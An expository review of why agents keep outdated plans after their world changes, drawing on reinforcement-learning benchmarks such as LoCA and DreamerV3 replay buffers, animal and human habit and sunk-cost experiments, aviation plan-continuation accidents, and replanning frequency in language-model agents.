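The score, called LoCA regret, is the sum over all checks of the share of runs the agent fails multiplied by the number of training steps between checks. If an agent is checked every 100 steps and fails all its runs at the first check, half at the second and none after that, its regret is 100 + 50 = 150.

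| Method on the grid | LoCA regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning (model-free) | 39.52 |
| Sarsa(λ) (model-free) | 14.92 |
| World model, recalculating only the current square | 1.72 |
| World model, recalculating every square | 0 |

The agent that recalculated every square also scored 0 when it learned its model at a tenth of the usual speed, because it had time to finish learning before phase 3.

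Van Seijen and colleagues also compared models that predict one, two or five steps ahead. When agents learned the second task from scratch, the five-step model had the lowest regret, 34.51 compared with 42.98 for the one-step model. After the first two phases of the test, the one-step model's regret fell to 1.68, while the five-step model's was 34.77. A prediction of where the agent will be in five steps depends on the choices the agent used to make along the way, so the five-step model has the same weakness as the successor representation.

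Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that had set records on Atari games by searching through possible actions with a learned model. They used a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The top of the hill was T1, and standing still at the bottom was T2. MuZero's regret was 2.24 at its best setting and 6.12 at the worst setting that solved the task, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa(λ) and 0 for an ideal model-based agent. MuZero therefore used only some of what it had learned about the new reward. They suspect that MuZero's model, like the five-step one, depended too much on the program's old behaviour.

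Reviewers of *The LoCA Regret* (2020) for the NeurIPS conference questioned how widely this result applies. They called the tasks toy problems and said that the paper didn't explain MuZero's settings clearly. One noted that an agent could adapt quickly and still score badly if its new behaviour fell just short of the required level of success. Another pointed out that a model-free program that memorises sequences of actions and their rewards might also adapt very fast. The test measures whether a program's behaviour changes but doesn't show how the program changes it.

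### Why later world-model agents failed

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. During phase 2, while the agent is still training near T1, they start it from points all over the area and compare its average reward with the best possible. An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible reward in both of the first two phases.

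Three model-based agents did about equally well on a small grid before the change. The agent that used a one-step model to recalculate a randomly chosen square after each step passed. An otherwise identical agent that recalculated only the square it was standing on failed, and so did one with a two-step model.

Sarsa(λ) also failed, but it earned more than these two agents because it kept going to T1 and collecting the reduced reward of 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. The agent that updated only its own square had low values inside the zone and high values just outside it, so it probably kept turning back at the border. An agent with partly revised values can therefore earn less than one whose values are completely stale.

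Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for good actions at each step, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on imagined experience generated by its model, much as Dyna does. The task was to move a jointed arm onto one of two targets, and both programs failed.

Part of the cause was the replay buffer, where these programs store past experience and draw samples to train their neural networks. When Wan and colleagues left the buffer alone, most of its samples from around T1 still showed the old reward, and DreamerV2 kept overestimating the reward there. When they cleared the buffer at the change, DreamerV2 learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because training a neural network on one part of an area can also change its predictions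 about other parts.

A modified Dyna agent without a neural network passed a Mountain Car version of the test. Its model kept information about different situations mostly separate, so new experience near T1 barely affected what it had learned about other situations. A similar agent with neural networks failed at every buffer size the researchers tried.

### Deleting only what has gone out of date

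An ordinary replay buffer deletes its oldest samples when it is full. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a buffer that instead deletes the oldest sample from the same neighbourhood as the new one. New experience near T1 then replaces old experience near T1 and leaves the rest of the buffer intact. During early random exploration, the program learns which situations are neighbours by recording which ones it can reach from each other in one step.

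With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all passed. DreamerV2 had predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 with a large ordinary buffer, but now predicted the correct 1 without forgetting T2. On Mountain Car, the Dyna agent needed about 30,000 stored samples, while an ordinary buffer of 4.5 million wasn't enough.

On a small grid, agents with large ordinary buffers came close to the best possible reward for a while and then got worse. They did well while new samples outnumbered old ones near T1 and the buffer still held samples from everywhere else. They got worse as new samples replaced the samples from elsewhere too. Testing these agents only during the good period would have suggested that they had adapted.

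Only rewards changed in these experiments. If a wall appeared between two neighbouring squares, they might no longer be neighbours, but the program would still treat them as neighbours because it doesn't update its measure of distance. Other researchers have tried different ways of keeping a change local. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the agent a separate model for each part of the area, and report that this also lets Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer agents adapt to local changes. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) keeps old samples in the buffer but trains more on those that can still improve the model.

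### Tests from 2025 and 2026

MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2019 to 2021. Recent experiments often use DreamerV2's successor, DreamerV3, which still learns most of its policy from imagined experience. Each imagined sequence is 15 steps long, according to *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026). Even if DreamerV3 corrects its world model immediately, its behaviour changes only after it has trained its policy with the corrected model.

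In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) tested DreamerV3 on a simulated walker whose motors changed during training. They compared a replay buffer that kept the whole history, one that kept only the newest 10,000 samples, and one designed to keep a varied selection of old and new experience. The table gives the average reward per run over the 90,000 frames after the change.

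| What changed | Whole history | Newest 10,000 | Varied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors fell to half strength permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor failed permanently | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors switched between full and half strength | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| Nothing | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Forgetting helped after a large permanent change but hurt when the old conditions came back. It also hurt when nothing changed, because the agent had less to learn from. Whenever something changed, the varied selection did about as well as the other two or better, but each method was run five times, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

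Small changes don't justify forgetting even if they are permanent. In another set of runs, discarding old samples lowered the score by 154 when the motors fell to 60% strength and raised it by 68 when they fell to 50%. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple estimate. Suppose a robot has 1,000 old measurements of how far a push moves it and 10 new ones, each with a variance of 1. If the true distance has shifted by M, its best estimate gives the old average a weight of

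(1/10) ÷ (M² + 1/1,000 + 1/10)

which is 90% for a shift of 0.1 and 9% for a shift of 1. After a small shift, a large number of slightly wrong measurements is still more useful than a few correct ones.

The agent also has to notice that something has changed. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, detects changes using DreamerV3's prediction errors. Every 100 frames, the program measures how many standard deviations the error is above its recent average, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. It reports a change when the total passes 8. If errors stayed 2.5 standard deviations above the recent average, the total would rise by 2 at each check and pass 8 at the fifth, after about 500 frames.

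When Yang doubled gravity, the program detected the change within 200 to 1,000 frames. Yang compared three responses, each starting at the moment of the change. Over the first 30,000 frames, the agent that discarded its old samples had an average score of 323, compared with 268 for the agent that changed nothing and 171 for the agent that started a new model from scratch. Later, the agent with the new model averaged 441, almost matching the 459 of the agent that discarded its old samples, while the agent that changed nothing remained at 256. When gravity increased less, the agent that changed nothing recovered to about 900, while the agent that discarded its old samples reached only about 716.

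Detecting a change was easier than choosing the right response. Yang and colleagues built a program that estimated from the walker's movements whether it should discard old samples. The program detected the permanent drop to half strength in all five runs, one episode after the drop, but recommended the better response in only three. Over all 24 recorded histories, it recommended the better response in 19. It also chose using the whole history, which a working robot couldn't do.

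These two papers have the same first author and mostly study the same simulated walker. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* reports only three runs for each change, all from one trained agent. The experiments also measure something different from the LoCA test. The walker keeps practising in the changed world, so they show how quickly it relearns, but not whether it could work out the consequences of a change for situations it hadn't revisited.

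*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of 43 grid worlds that agents first explore without any reward. The benchmark then tests prediction, change detection, and planning separately. This could help distinguish an agent that misses a change from one that detects it but can't plan around it.

### Planning over subgoals

A learner with a correct model may still have too many states to revalue. Goal-space planning reduces the work by first calculating values for a few subgoals. In *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022), each subgoal has a set of states that count as reaching it and a set of states from which the agent considers pursuing it. For each subgoal, the agent learns a small model that predicts the reward collected on the way and how much the delay discounts later rewards. It uses these models to calculate the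 subgoals' values, then uses those values to estimate the values of individual states.

Suppose the corridor had 100 squares, with a subgoal at every twentieth. If the reward at the end dropped, the agent could update the value of square 20 by recalculating the values of five subgoals instead of 81 squares. If a door closed between squares 40 and 60, the agent would have to relearn only the models that cover that stretch. *A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists quick adaptation to small changes among the aims of this design.

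In its PinBall example, the agent steers a ball around obstacles using nine randomly placed subgoals. The 2022 paper also takes the subgoals as given and leaves their discovery to a more complete agent. Such an agent can lower the value of a subgoal that has become useless, but it can't replace it with a better one. If a shortcut opened between two subgoals that the agent had never linked, the agent would have to learn a model of the new link before planning to use it.

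### A world model that stays the same

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that an agent must have learned a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals with several stages. The model can be implicit in the agent's policy rather than a separate part of the program, and the proof gives a method for extracting it from the agent's choices.

The method is to let the agent pursue either of two incompatible goals and observe which one it picks. Suppose the traveller will try the bridge 100 times and can aim to find it open either more than k times or at most k times. If she chooses well, the value of k at which she switches goals shows roughly how likely she thinks the bridge is to be open.

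For an environment with a fixed set of states, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability, n is the largest number of stages in the goals, and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. If P is 0.9, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045. With n at 2, the limit is about 0.45, which says little. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions doesn't need a world model at all.

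The theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, so it covers an agent that is given new goals but not one whose world changes. Suppose the traveller wrote a card listing the best action for every goal and situation when the bridge was open with probability 0.9. Someone could extract the 0.9 from the card, and they would still get 0.9 after the flood because the card would be the same. The traveller would now do badly at many of her goals, so she would no longer meet the theorem's conditions, but the theorem doesn't imply that she would rewrite the card.

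Richens and colleagues say their result shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They contrast this result with a 2024 theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that can adapt to many changes in their environment. Such agents need to know what causes what, but an agent that only has to pursue new goals in the same environment does not.

An experiment can also change the goal and keep the world fixed. *Latent learning* (2025) describes a test in which agents learn to find 15 objects in a maze, passing five others that they never have to find. The experimenters then ask them to go to those five. An agent that succeeds has used something it learned while pursuing other goals. Because the maze stays the same, success doesn't show that the agent would change its route if a door closed.

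## Experiments and accident records: animals and people

Van Seijen and colleagues modelled their Local Change Adaptation test on experiments in which psychologists teach a rat or a person to earn a reward and then change the reward's value. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in 1981.

### A food that becomes unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind free. They then made each rat dislike one of the two kinds by injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after it ate that kind. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. Rats that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free ones.

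Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing had a bad result, because pressing produced nothing. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad. A learner with only a cached value for pressing would have pressed at the old rate.

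In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once the pellets became unpleasant, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning that a situation triggers an action regardless of the action's current outcome. A rat that keeps pressing has a stale plan in the strict sense if it really has come to dislike the pellets, which experimenters check by offering it some.

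Repetition doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that their rats still responded to the change after extensive training. They had taught each rat more than one action, with a different reward for each, whereas Adams's rats had only one lever and one reward.

### Trying to give people a habit

For years only one experiment had shown the same shift in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys to earn two snacks. Some did this for one day and others for three, and then each person ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. The one-day group then pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

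de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce such habits, including two close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

| Task | People | Less training | More training | Change before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 | Experimenters disconnected one wrist |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 | Experimenters removed one earphone |
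| Press a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 | Some coins began to cost points |
| Press a key for snacks, New York | 64 | 1 day | 3 days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Press a key for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day | 3 days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people less flexible. In the shock experiment, people pressed 74% less for the disconnected wrist and 2% less for the other, and the groups did not differ reliably. In the New York experiment, the three-day group had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times, and both groups adjusted. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but the people with the most training adjusted at least as well as those with half as much.

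Later researchers also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, though they disagreed about why. Eva Pool's group, and then Rani Gera's, noticed that many people kept pressing for the unwanted snack after only one day. They suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that two more days make no difference.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack. Someone full of popcorn may be happy to earn some for later, in which case her plan isn't stale. The researchers replaced the snacks with gold and diamonds worth real money, and before the test they told each student that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Of 107 students, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, including 40 of the 52 trained for three days and 31 of the 55 trained for one. Students who adapted less also tended to rate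 the costly reward as more pleasant (a correlation of 0.32). The researchers found weaker correlations, 0.20 and 0.28, in the two earlier teams' data. All three correlations are modest, so still wanting the reward probably explains only some of the persistence.

People may also form habits and then override them. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people who had practised one set of responses for longer favoured it when they answered within about half a second to a second. The bias had largely gone when they took two and a half to three seconds. This suggests that an old response can be ready before people have worked out the new one, and that they have time to correct themselves in laboratory tests without time pressure.

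A laboratory may also be a poor place to form habits. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, put a game on people's own phones. Players could dig for gold whenever they liked. The gold was worth real money, and each visit cost a little of it. Some players got a message on the third day, and others on the tenth, that their warehouse was full and any more gold they found that day would be worthless.

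The researchers estimated that visits then fell to about 12% of the previous day's level among players with short training, and to 23% and 28% in the two groups with long training. This is the pattern Adams found in rats. However, Gera and colleagues had to replace their preregistered statistical model because the number of visits varied too much for it. A separate index of how far each of the 133 players adapted also showed no difference, averaging 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training. The result needs to be replicated before it can settle the question.

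### Choices in two steps

Experimenters can also check for recalculation on every trial instead of changing a reward once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people each play 201 trials of a two-step game. The player first picked one of two symbols. Each symbol led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. On whichever screen appeared, the player chose between two more options, whose chances of paying money drifted slowly.

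Suppose symbol A usually leads to the pink screen and symbol B to the blue one. A player picks A, lands on blue by chance, and wins. She now puts her chance of winning on blue at 0.7 and on pink at 0.5. Symbol A is then worth

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

and symbol B is worth

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

so she should switch to B. A model-free learner that credits the win to its first choice would pick A again.

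Players used both cached and recalculated values. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect depended on whether the symbol had led to its usual screen, as it should if they were using a world model. In the best-fitting mixture, the median player gave cached values a weight of 61% and recalculated values 39%.

A person may have good reason to rely on cached values here. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that players of the original game gained little by working out the better choice, so doing so may not have been worth the mental effort.

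Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, question whether people were using cached values at all. Players given fuller instructions chose almost entirely by recalculation. The researchers also showed by simulation that a player who plans carefully but misunderstands the rules can look like a mixture of planner and habit-follower. In the terms used for the three travellers, such a player has a false belief rather than a stale plan.

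Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022) instead gave people a simpler version of the game with almost no explanation. Healthy volunteers played three sessions of 300 trials, and by the third only 10 of 67 showed clear signs of using a world model. When the experimenters explained how the game worked, planning increased strongly, and by a similar amount in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

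Yet the volunteers had learned in the first session to expect the usual transition, because they pressed the second key in about 399 milliseconds after that transition and 514 after the rare one. Their choices at the first step showed no sign of this knowledge. A person can therefore use information to prepare her next movement without using it to choose, even when it would improve her plan.

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also simulated three kinds of player with a mistaken model of the game, and all three fitted the data worse than the standard accounts. This counts against false beliefs as the explanation, although people could misunderstand it in many other ways.

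### New rewards and new routes

People may find some changes easier to plan around than others. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) compared changed rewards with changed transitions, and *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of this kind. People first see two sequences of three pictures. Suppose the sequence A, B, C leads to a reward of 10, and the sequence D, E, F leads to a reward of 1. In the next stage, people see only what follows B and E.

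| | What follows B | What follows E |
|---|---|---|
| At first | C, then 10 | F, then 1 |
| Rewards change | C, then 1 | F, then 10 |
| Transitions change | F, then 1 | C, then 10 |

Either change makes D a better starting point than A. The person hasn't seen A or D since the change, so she has to infer this. If she recalculated everything from a correct world model, she would do equally well after both changes. If she relied on a successor representation, she would adjust to the new rewards but not to the new transitions.

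In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted more readily to new rewards than to new transitions. People may therefore store part of the calculation and redo the rest.

But they may also learn about changes in a sequence more slowly than about changes in reward. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) includes a simulated learner of this kind, which recalculates fully but updates its beliefs about transitions at a third of the rate it uses for rewards. A fork like the one at the end of the corridor can help distinguish the two accounts, because a full planner can switch to the unused branch when the reward there rises, without learning any new transitions.

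### A method that still works

In 1942 Abraham Luchins published a study of people who kept using a method after an easier one became available. He asked them to measure water using three jars. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, a person can fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. The same method solved the next few problems.

Then Luchins gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised method still works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is simpler to fill the 23 jar and pour off 3. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while hardly anyone in a comparison group without the practice did. Many of the practised group then failed a problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, where 28 − 3 works but the old method doesn't.

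Like the agent in Sutton's shortcut maze, these people had a method that kept working, so nothing prompted them to look for another. They overlooked the short method rather than rejecting it. Until the old method failed, they lost only a few seconds per problem by using it, and checking every problem for a shortcut would also have taken time.

Deciding to look for a better plan may not be enough, because a person can sincerely reconsider her plan and still examine mostly the evidence that led her to it. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave expert chess players a position with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar sequence said they were searching for something better, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the sequence they already had.

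In 2015, Sarah Pope and colleagues compared 104 people with 15 baboons on a computer task. Both groups practised a sequence of touches that led to a reward, and the sequence still worked after a direct route appeared. Most people kept using the sequence, while practice had almost no effect on the baboons. The people may have assumed that the experimenter wanted them to follow the sequence, which the baboons presumably didn't consider.

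### Money already spent

People in the water-jar problems overlooked a better method. In sunk-cost experiments, people usually know about the alternative, and the experimenter tests whether past spending keeps them from taking it.

The best-known examples are in a 1985 paper by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer. In one, people imagined running an airline developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. A rival had just brought out a better one. Of 48 people told that the company had already spent $9 million of a $10 million budget, 41 said they would spend the last million. In another version, nothing had been spent and an employee suggested putting the company's last $1 million of research money into such a plane. Only 10 of 60 people agreed.

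However, the stories also differ in how close the project was to completion. In the first, it was 90% complete, so the last million would probably produce a finished plane. In the second, people had less reason to expect one. A nearly finished project can be worth finishing for the same reason that the traveller at p = 0.3 should keep to the bridge once she has her permit. In 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and completion separately and found that people responded to completion, not to the money spent.

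Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment avoids this problem. Sixty people had asked to buy season tickets, and the box office randomly charged each of them $15, $13 or $8. All of them had the same plays left to see. In the first half of the season, those who paid the full $15 went to 4.1 plays on average, and those who got either discount went to about 3.3. In the second half there was no clear difference.

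Later studies have found that money already spent influences people's imagined choices, but not always their actual behaviour. In 2014 the Many Labs project asked people in 36 samples to imagine having a ticket to a football match on a freezing day. They were slightly more willing to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. But when Nadine Ketel and colleagues gave students random discounts on extra tutorials, in a study published in 2016, the price a student paid had little effect on attendance overall.

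### Time already waited

As late as 2012, Wikenheiser and Redish, in *Sunk costs account for rats’ decisions on an intertemporal foraging task*, described the evidence for sunk-cost effects in nonhuman animals as mixed at best. In 2018, Brian Sweis and colleagues reported the effect in mice, rats and people, using closely matched tasks.

The rodents had limited time to collect food from four places, each with a different flavour. On arrival, the animal heard a tone that indicated how long the food would take. It could move on or enter a waiting area, where a countdown began and from which it could leave at any time. People had 30 minutes to collect four kinds of video clips. They saw a download bar for each offer and could wait to watch a four-second clip (*Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, 2021).

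With 10 seconds left on the countdown, for example, the reward and the remaining wait are the same however long the animal has already waited. Yet all three species were more likely to stay if they had waited longer. Time spent deciding whether to accept the offer didn't have this effect, so the animals weren't simply responding to time spent at the restaurant.

Torben Ott and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2022. An animal's willingness to wait may vary from visit to visit, perhaps with its appetite. Suppose a mouse is patient on half its visits and never leaves. On the other half it is impatient, and has a 50% chance of leaving in each five-second period. When it starts a 10-second wait, its chance of staying to the end is

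0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

Now look only at visits where the mouse has already waited 10 seconds and has 10 left. Three-quarters of the impatient visits have ended by then, so 80% of those that remain are patient ones. The chance of staying to the end is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85

The mouse never takes past waiting into account. It seems more committed after a longer wait only because most of the impatient visits have dropped out of the comparison. Similar results in three species therefore don't establish that all three honour sunk costs.

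*Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions is informed by both the spent and remaining costs* (2022) estimates each animal's longest acceptable delay for each flavour from the offers it takes and skips. It reports the effect mainly after an animal has accepted an offer beyond that limit. Accepting such an offer is a mistake by the animal's own standards, and the time it has already waited affects whether it corrects the mistake. In people, the effect also depends on how much attention they pay to the delay, according to *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*.

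### Staying with an unsolved problem

Time spent on a goal can also bring a person closer to it without any visible result. Someone trying the combinations of a lock fails every time until the last attempt, but each failure rules out one combination.

Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tested whether people use this hidden progress when they choose goals. In an online game, 175 students tried to discover the recipes for six potions, with no reward for making them. On each of 144 trials, a student picked a potion, combined ingredients in some order, and saw whether it worked.

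A potion that needed two of the four ingredients had 12 possible recipes. After six different recipes had failed, the student's success rate was still zero, but her chance of guessing correctly on the next try had doubled from one in twelve to one in six.

Molinaro and colleagues compared several models of how students chose potions. A model that combined past success with the share of recipes still untried best explained the choices of about 63% of students. A model that used visible improvement instead was the best fit for about 12%. Students generally preferred potions they hadn't mastered but were close to solving.

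This is evidence that people consider what they expect to learn, but the measure is ambiguous. The number of recipes a student has tried reflects both how close she is to the answer and how much effort she has put in, so a student who honoured sunk costs would also stay with a half-solved potion. A general habit of repeating the last choice doesn't explain the result, because the researchers allowed for that and reached the same conclusion.

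The study also provides little evidence on whether people value a skill for its later uses. One four-ingredient potion combined the recipes of two simpler ones. Students who solved it needed fewer attempts (16.7) than for a comparable potion without this link (22.1), so knowledge from one goal helped with another. But the researchers found only partial evidence that such links affected which potions students chose, beyond making some potions quicker to solve.

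Some students did get worse results later because they practised only what they knew. A group of eight kept returning to a few potions. They succeeded on 67% of trials while they could choose, but on 46% when the experimenters then tested them on every potion. The largest group, 75 students, explored more widely, and their success rate rose from 59% to 86%. Eight people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their results fit the case of the farmer who never tries another crop.

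### Crews who kept to the plan

Subjects in these experiments can lose an afternoon or a few coins at most, but continuing with a plan can also be fatal. On 1 June 1999, the crew of American Airlines flight 1420 continued their approach to Little Rock, Arkansas, as thunderstorms reached the airport. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and eleven people died, including the captain. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crew for continuing the approach and for failing to make sure that the spoilers, panels on the wings that help an aircraft stop, had opened after landing.

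Aviation researchers use the term plan continuation error for continuing with an original plan when conditions call for another. Much of the interest in these errors goes back to a 1994 NTSB review of 37 major US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which crew errors played a part. Investigators had identified 302 errors. NASA psychologist Judith Orasanu and her colleagues analysed the decision errors among them and found that the most common was continuing as planned despite signs that the crew should change the plan.

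Orasanu distinguished crews that misjudged their situation from crews that judged it correctly but chose a poor response. Only the second kind of crew could have had a stale plan in the strict sense. As a storm builds, each new report may look only slightly worse than the last, so a crew can miss the point at which the approach stopped being the better choice. The NTSB also found that in 31 of the 37 accidents a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's error. In those cases, one pilot may have had information that the other needed.

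An accident report seldom shows which of these happened. The cockpit recording may show that a pilot mentioned the storm, but not how dangerous he thought it was. In simulator studies, researchers can ask pilots how dangerous they think a storm is.

In a 2002 study by Douglas Wiegmann, Juliane Goh and David O'Hare, private pilots flew a simulated cross-country flight by sight and met cloud and poor visibility either early or late in the journey. The pilots who met the weather early flew on for longer before turning away, and they judged it to be better than the late group did. Sunk costs would have had the opposite effect, because the late group had already invested more time. Pilots with less experience also flew further into the weather. These results suggest that pilots pressed on more because they misjudged the weather than because of sunk costs, at least in a simulator, where they had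 no real appointment to keep.

Pilots may also have sound reasons to carry on. Near the destination, the rest of the planned flight is short, while a diversion may be long and use fuel the crew wants to save. Passengers, controllers and ground staff expect the aircraft at a particular place. The same kinds of reason can favour keeping the bridge plan after buying a permit. The crew has to weigh them against the danger, and a small chance of a crash can outweigh a large saving in time.

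### Judging the decision after the crash

Investigators judge these decisions already knowing how the flight ended. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who had read that a particular outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than people who hadn't, even when he told them to answer as if they didn't know. This effect, called hindsight bias, may also lead an investigator who knows that a storm caused a crash to overestimate how clear the danger was from the cockpit.

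Key Dismukes, Benjamin Berman and Loukia Loukopoulos tried to reduce this bias in *The Limits of Expertise* (2007), which re-examines 19 US airline accidents. They asked whether other experienced pilots, knowing only what each crew knew, might have done the same, rather than why the crew missed what later became obvious. They concluded that skilled pilots were often vulnerable to the same errors.

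Accident records also leave out the flights that continued and landed safely. Suppose investigators study 12 accidents in bad weather and find that 9 crews had continued as planned and 3 had diverted. They cannot tell from these counts whether continuing was riskier than diverting without knowing how many crews made each choice, including those that landed safely.

| Of 100,000 flights that met such weather | Accidents per 100,000 that continued | Accidents per 100,000 that diverted |
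|---|---|---|
| 75,000 continued and 25,000 diverted | 12 | 12 |
| 25,000 continued and 75,000 diverted | 36 | 4 |

Continuing is no more dangerous than diverting in the first case and nine times as dangerous in the second, although the 12 accident reports are the same in both.

In the NTSB's 1994 review, just over half of the accident flights were running late, compared with at most a third of flights in general. The NTSB had no similar baseline for how often crews continue in doubtful conditions.

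In a 1999 study, Dale Rhoda and Margo Pawlak matched radar records of storms with the paths of aircraft arriving at Dallas/Fort Worth. Pilots flew through the storm in about two-thirds of nearly 2,000 encounters. They were more likely to do so when they were close to the airport, running late, or following another aircraft. Following another aircraft can be sensible because its flight provides fresh evidence about the storm, though the storm may change before the next aircraft arrives.

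Landing records show even more persistence. Airlines generally require a crew to break off an approach if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable near the ground. A 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report found that crews continued to land in about 97% of such cases, and almost all of them landed safely.

A pilot therefore gets little warning from experience. If continuing an unstable approach led to an accident once in 10,000 times, a pilot who did it 100 times in a career would have a 99% chance of never having one. Each safe landing would seem to confirm that continuing was right.

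## Experiments on language-model agents

A language model is a program trained to continue text. In a language-model agent, this text, called the context, describes a task and what has happened so far, and the model continues it with the next action, such as clicking a link or searching for a flight. Another program carries out the action and adds the result to the context, which the model reads again before its next step.

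### A plan kept as text

These agents usually keep their plans in the context too. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can write a new plan before its next action or write only the action, in which case it continues with the old plan.

Suppose the traveller were an agent of this kind. Her context might contain the line "the bridge is almost certainly open", then the plan "buy a permit and cross the bridge", then the hiker's report of a flood. The report doesn't delete the earlier lines. Each time the model processes the text, it has to infer that the flood casts doubt on the first line, and that the first line was the reason for the plan. Unlike a BDI agent, it has no separate belief revision function to do this.

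Paglieri and colleagues call a plan's gradual loss of usefulness "plan drift". To Russell and Wefald's comparison of gains and costs, they add a cost of instability, because a poor new plan may send the agent back the way it came:

instability cost = k × f × (1 − Q)

Here f is how often the agent replans, Q is the average quality of its plans, and k is a constant. If Q is 0.9, the penalty is 0.1k for replanning at every step and 0.02k for replanning at every fifth step. The formula illustrates the idea, and its terms were not measured.

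### How often to replan

In a test of the idea, Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, played 100 games in each of two text worlds. In one, the agent searches a network of places and sees only those next to it. The other is Crafter, a simple game modelled on Minecraft. The agent had to follow one of three schedules, planning at every step, at fixed intervals, or never.

In both worlds, the agent did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. In the network, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most. Both worlds paused while the model planned, so time pressure can't explain the result, though it could in most of the Tileworld runs. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent planning causes instability and also lengthens the context, which makes models use important information less well.

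When told to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never, so the researchers trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. It first learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then practised the game with a small penalty for writing plans. It scored 0.387, compared with 0.379 for the larger model, and wrote 85% less text, but it had practised Crafter and the larger model hadn't. The imitation stage was also essential, because without it, an agent that planned during practice did worse than one that didn't.

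### Planning on assumptions

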